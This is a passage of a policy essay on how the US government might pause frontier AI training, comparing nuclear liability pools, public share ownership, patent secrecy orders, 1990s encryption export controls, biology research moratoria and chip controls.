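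In 1975 Congress began shifting the cost of nuclear accidents from taxpayers to the industry. If the cost of an accident exceeds the damaged plant's own insurance, every reactor owner now has to contribute to a common fund, which can reach more than $16 billion. This gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar fund for AI might make OpenAI and Google less tolerant of dangerous training at each other's laboratories.

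A liability cap offered in return for pausing would probably attract AI developers less than the nuclear cap attracted reactor builders, because AI developers have been building without one. The cap might become more valuable if courts made developers pay for attacks by their models. Congress could then limit it to licensed developers and withdraw it from any that ignored a stop order. But Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance and compensation work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which would not be possible for a catastrophe on the scale some developers warn about. It also calls for licensing and a legal power to halt dangerous work.

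### A national project or a share in the companies

Most proposals for a "Manhattan Project for AI" aim to speed up AI development. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme to race for human-level AI. A year later President Trump compared his Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI for scientific research, to the Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission works with AI companies rather than taking them over.

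Others want public ownership to bring the industry under control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed partial public ownership of the industry in June 2026. He wants the public to be able to "slow it down", according to his Senate office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

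His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the shares of large AI companies, payable in shares, which a new public fund would hold. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would use the fund's votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

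Owning half the shares would not automatically let the fund stop a training run, because shareholders don't normally vote on such decisions. Board seats would matter more. In his op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposed giving the public as many seats as the other shareholders have. A tied vote would then block any training budget that needed board approval.

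Trump is also interested in the government owning part of the AI industry, mainly as an investment. His administration took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. By June 2026 the government had stakes or special rights in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI then offered the government a 5% stake worth nearly $43 billion and wanted other American developers to contribute the same share to a public fund, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

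*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in an interview published on October 1, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that by December he was considering a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the company did not need government help.

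None of these discussions had produced a stake in a frontier developer by early December. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) explains that Trump bought into Intel under an existing chipmaking law, while a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress. Even then, a small stake might not help the government secure a pause. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) notes that the Intel shares came without board seats. A 5% stake in OpenAI on similar terms would give the government no say over training.

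### Whether a government owner would slow down

Government ownership would remove most of the legal obstacles to a pause. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the government would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut four plutonium reactors. The plants belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so he did not need a new law, and no private owner could claim that he had taken its property. A president who controlled a national AI laboratory could stop a training run the same way.

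A public fund with shares in every developer would also have less reason to want them to race. In the invented example of companies A and B, each gains by continuing while the other pauses. But an owner of half of each company would care about their combined result, which is 6 if both pause and 4 if either continues. If OpenAI won customers from Google, the fund would gain on one holding and lose on the other. Common ownership could therefore partly replace a fine, as long as the owner valued safety as well as profit.

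A government that owns an industry can also race hard, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. It owned every weapons plant while its arsenal grew from fewer than 10 weapons in 1946 to more than 31,000 in 1967. President Johnson closed reactors because the country had more plutonium than it needed. The US government is unlikely to decide soon that it has more AI than it needs, and owning American AI companies would give it no control over Chinese ones. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI might provoke rivals to sabotage it.

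A government with a financial interest in AI would have another reason to hurry. Sanders's fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for every American. If a pause cut the companies' value by a fifth, each payment would fall by about $200. A fund with half the shares would bear half of the loss, although Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. Members of Congress would soon hear from constituents about the smaller payments.

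Trump already judges government stakes in companies by the money they make. In the interview published on October 1, he boasted that the Intel shares had made the government about $60 billion. He also told TIME (2026) that America was far ahead in AI and "I want to keep winning". Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the government also takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from some chip sales to China. The government therefore earns money from sales that make an American pause riskier.

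The AEC faced this conflict because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and by the early 1970s critics doubted that it could do both honestly. In 1974 Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to the NRC. If the government did buy into AI companies, it would be wise to separate its roles as shareholder and regulator from the start. Trump has raised a related problem, telling reporters that a stake in Nvidia could lead to claims of insider trading. An official who knew that a stop order was coming would have information that other investors lacked.

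Lichtenberg quotes a different objection to public ownership from David Sacks, who warns that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. That risk seems greatest if the government runs the only advanced AI project. A monopoly would also leave no independent developer that could stop work on its own, as OpenAI did in September 2026. At Hanford, plutonium production continued after DuPont withdrew.

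A government that wanted a pause might do better with a "golden share" than with ordinary shares. SAN reports that when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government obtained the right to veto decisions such as plant closures without taking equity. A similar veto over very large training runs would give officials control without tying public money to the companies' growth. But Washington had leverage over U.S. Steel because the sale needed its approval, and an AI developer that wanted nothing from the government would have little reason to agree.

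### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear controls work partly because reactors need scarce material. In the 1940s only a few very large plants could make plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Atomic Energy Commission could recall material it had lent. An AI model's weights, by contrast, fit on portable drives, and a copy can spread while the original is locked away. Even in the nuclear field, information was harder to control than material. In March 1979 a judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information.

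Copying makes a finished model hard to withdraw, but it matters less for a pause in training, because training still needs a great many chips in one place or closely linked. The government could apply the old fuel rule to those chips by buying the largest clusters and leasing them to developers. Officials could then stop a training run by ending the lease, much as the AEC could recall uranium. Buying the clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government would need to keep buying chips as developers' needs grew.

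Nuclear energy and AI differ even more in their history of ownership. The government created the nuclear industry and already owned its plants in 1946, whereas private investors paid for frontier AI. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, and the Constitution would require fair payment if the government took the company over. Sanders tries to avoid that payment by calling his transfer of shares a tax, which the companies would certainly challenge. A new owner would also take on the companies' obligations, and about 80% of the computing commitments described in Anthropic's draft prospectus could not be cancelled.

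The NRC could put inspectors at every American reactor, but too many people run downloaded AI models for any agency to watch them all. Inspection would suit the training of frontier models much better, because only a handful of companies do it, in a limited number of very large data centres. Two resident inspectors at each would be cheap, but they would need to understand what the chips were doing, which is harder than checking that control-room operators are awake.

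## Government holds on cryptography and virus research

Research in cryptography and biology is harder to stop than a car factory or a reactor, because a scientist can carry the important part in a notebook or on a disk. Since the 1950s the US government has tried to hold back some of this work with secrecy orders, export licences, appeals to scientists and conditions on grants. These measures have often delayed publication or sales but have rarely stopped privately funded research.

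### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop an inventor from disclosing an invention, even if the inventor has never worked for the government or taken its money. The Patent and Trademark Office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, according to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

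The mildest orders only restrict exports. Stricter ones stop the inventor from describing the invention to outsiders, which rules out most investors, manufacturers and customers. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary or petition the Patent Office to cancel an order. The Patent Office expects only about five such petitions a year, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025).

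At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and cancelled 40. None of the new orders applied to private inventors (those who were neither government employees nor contractors), compared with 25 in 2023.

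The government owes compensation, but inventors seldom get much. An agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But the inventor has to prove a loss, and the secrecy order makes it hard to find customers who could help prove it. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes an inventor named Constant who claimed to have lost financing and licensing deals. His case went to trial, but he recovered nothing because the judges found his evidence speculative. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

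The Act would do little to pause AI. It applies to inventions in patent applications, so a developer can avoid it by keeping its training methods as trade secrets. It also bans disclosure rather than use, so a company under an order could probably keep using the invention to train models.

### The encryption orders of 1978

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the order included no justification, end date or information about appeals.

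A group of inventors, most of them from Seattle, received another order that spring, covering their device for scrambling voices on telephones and CB radios. The device cost about $100, far less than its competitors. Time reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, but they turned down both.

NSA staff disagreed about whether to keep the scrambler secret. A declassified history, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), shows that two of the agency's directorates saw no reason for secrecy. NSA official Howard Rosenblum wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that ran intelligence operations favored secrecy.

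The government backed down after the inventors went to the press, cancelling Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order on October 11, about six months after issuing it. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA explained that the dangers "were less severe than originally perceived". Private inventors could protest publicly, which a defence contractor would usually avoid because it needs the government's business. A U.S. House committee later found that the secrecy system operated "without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny", but Congress left the Act in force.

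### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Academics who weren't seeking patents were harder to control. In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might violate arms-export law. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. But some students let their professors present for them so that their universities would have to defend the work.

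Grants gave officials somewhat more influence, but only enough to obtain a short delay in publication. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that publishing work proposed by the cryptographers Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could damage national security. The NSA suggested that the two discuss funding with it instead. The NSF funded Adleman itself, but required him to wait up to 60 days for officials to review any results that might need classification before he published them. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated a different version.

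A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The group considered making this compulsory but thought researchers were more likely to cooperate if they had a choice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors.

Wallerstein leaves open whether this system could work in other fields, but points out that cryptography was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the technical skill to judge those papers. Even so, the agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. Lawyers in 2026 similarly doubted that the White House's review of AI models would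 stay optional. The NSA asked researchers only to show it their papers, so their cooperation is poor evidence that they would have stopped work if asked.

### Export licences and the Bernstein case

By the 1990s anyone with a personal computer could run encryption software. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so American companies needed a licence to export it. They could generally sell mass-market software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of these keys in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. The 128-bit keys in the American version of the Netscape browser had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

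The rules also applied to academics. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Officials said he needed a licence for both the code and his paper about it, though they later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of most civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The new rules still treated posting code on the internet as an export, but exempted the same code printed in a book.

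In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three appeals judges held that the licensing rules for exporting encryption code violated the First Amendment. They found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. Officials had almost unlimited discretion over licences and could avoid the 90-day deadline by referring an application to the president. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought exporting code was closer to conduct than speech, because most people want to run encryption code and have no interest in reading it.

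The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department exempted most publicly available source code. Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining rules. According to his website, cr.yp.to, a government lawyer told the judge in October 2002 that officials did not want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". The judge relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional.

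*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed (2003)* argues that the government avoided a binding ruling against it by softening its rules whenever it looked likely to lose. A government could use the same tactic to protect its power over AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic before a court could rule on it. But Bernstein's lawsuit still helped win cryptographers most of the freedom they wanted, so a developer might gain a lot by suing even if it never wins in court.

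Under the majority's reasoning, a limit on training would also probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing AI research. The judges contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits, which has little to do with speech even though a city could abuse it to punish a newspaper. A limit on how many chips a company may use for training looks more like the permit law, while a rule that stopped researchers from explaining how they trained a model would look much more like the rule Bernstein challenged.

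### Why the encryption controls failed

The most obvious problem with controlling encryption software was that people could copy it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Export controls exempted books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters printed its source code, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers.

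Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing customers to these rivals because of the rules. Banks and online shops wanted stronger protection. More than half the members of the House co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

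The Clinton administration also tried an incentive, letting companies export software with stronger, 56-bit keys from 1997 if they promised to add "key recovery" within two years. Key recovery gives investigators a way to obtain a user's key. Some companies accepted, but few customers wanted a product that gave the government access to their data, and officials dropped the condition in 1998. In January 2000 they let companies sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

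It is hard to say how much the courts contributed, because officials announced the main changes in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, while industry was also lobbying hard. The controls had some success. For much of the 1990s, many foreigners used weaker encryption than Americans did because they had nothing better available in standard American software. But the weak versions remained in use long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites to fall back on 1990s export encryption and then break it.

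### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists stopped some of their own research without being ordered to. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other involved DNA from viruses that might cause cancer.

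Researchers seem to have complied. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and they could continue other research. Researchers knew when the moratorium would be reconsidered, and none of them had customers waiting for a product. A pause by AI developers would lack some of these advantages, although they too could set a date to reconsider it and limit it to a narrow range of work.

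In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded. It could enforce the rules by cutting off their grants. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, lost federal grants after he tried an unapproved gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy in 1980.

The NIH rules did not bind companies that paid for their own work, such as Genentech, founded in 1976. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none. Most companies said they would follow the rules anyway, partly because they feared an accident would lead to stricter laws.

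The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress did. In the summer of 1976, it got Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months. In 1977, it passed an ordinance covering every laboratory in the city, regardless of who paid for the research.

### The pause on virus experiments

A later federal pause relied on grants. In 2011, two teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, flu researchers responded with a voluntary year-long moratorium on such research. In 2014, a laboratory accident may have exposed as many as 75 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to live anthrax.

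On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The Department of Health and Human Services said it had stopped work under existing contracts but could only ask researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the government made the same request of researchers funded by other sources.

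The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later let ten of them continue, The New York Times reported in 2017. An agency head could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Tests of naturally occurring viruses could also continue unless researchers expected the tests to make the viruses more dangerous.

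NIH depended on researchers to describe their own work honestly. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that NIH decided the pause did not cover work by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, largely because of EcoHealth's own assurances. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but any regulator would face this problem. If officials had to ask an AI developer whether its next training run was dangerous enough for a pause to cover it, the developer would have an obvious reason to say no.

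The pause was supposed to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. NIH lifted it on December 19, 2017, and HHS began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them (NIH, 2017). A delay that long could ruin an AI company, so a developer would want officials to have a deadline for finishing the new rules.

In May 2025 President Trump imposed broader restrictions. He ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and in countries without adequate oversight. He also told agencies to suspend funding for such work in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but officials missed the deadline. Anyone who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years, a serious threat to universities that rely on those grants for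 much of their other research.

Trump also asked for a plan to govern research that receives no federal funding, including proposals for new laws where the government lacked authority. An experiment at Boston University had drawn attention to this gap in 2022. Researchers there combined parts of two variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. When critics asked why NIH had not reviewed the work, the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

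### Whether the government could stop AI companies by withholding money

Withholding research grants would barely affect the leading AI companies, because their money comes from customers and investors. It would mostly stop university researchers, who rarely have enough chips to train a frontier model and who do some of the independent safety research that companies might neglect.

The government could attach conditions to other kinds of help. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites where private companies could build AI data centres. A lease on one of them could require the tenant to stop training if officials asked. A developer that needed electricity quickly might accept, but it could also build on private land, as most developers do now.

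Rules for government-funded work can still influence private companies, as the NIH rules influenced Genentech. An AI company might adopt a federal testing standard because customers expect it or it might help in a lawsuit. But Genentech could follow the NIH rules and keep developing products, while an AI company that followed a request to stop training would have to delay its next product. Such rules are therefore much more likely to lead private companies to take precautions than to pause.

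### Whether chips give the government more control

A government has more leverage over AI than it had over encryption. A programmer with an ordinary computer could write and test an encryption program, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Since 2022 the United States has used this dependence on a few companies to restrict China's supply of chips.

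Foreign competition could weaken chip controls as it weakened encryption controls, but probably more slowly. Huawei makes its own AI chips, and American restrictions give Chinese customers more reason to buy them. But building an advanced chip industry takes years and enormous sums of money, whereas foreign programmers could produce strong encryption from published research in a few months. Smugglers can also move chips, although hiding enough of them for a frontier training run is much harder than copying encryption software.

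The main weakness inside the United States is that no law clearly allows officials to forbid developers from training on chips they already own or rent. Congress would need to give an agency that power.

Restricting chips also gives officials much less control over a finished model than over its training, because running a model takes far fewer chips and published weights spread as easily as PGP did.

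Encryption also once depended partly on special hardware. The Seattle scrambler was a physical device, and in 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government keep copies of the keys. The chip failed partly because people could use encryption software on ordinary computers instead. If better training methods eventually let people build dangerous models on ordinary computers, chip controls will stop working for the same reason. The most advanced models still require large clusters, so a government trying to enforce a pause through chip controls has a better chance now than it may have later.
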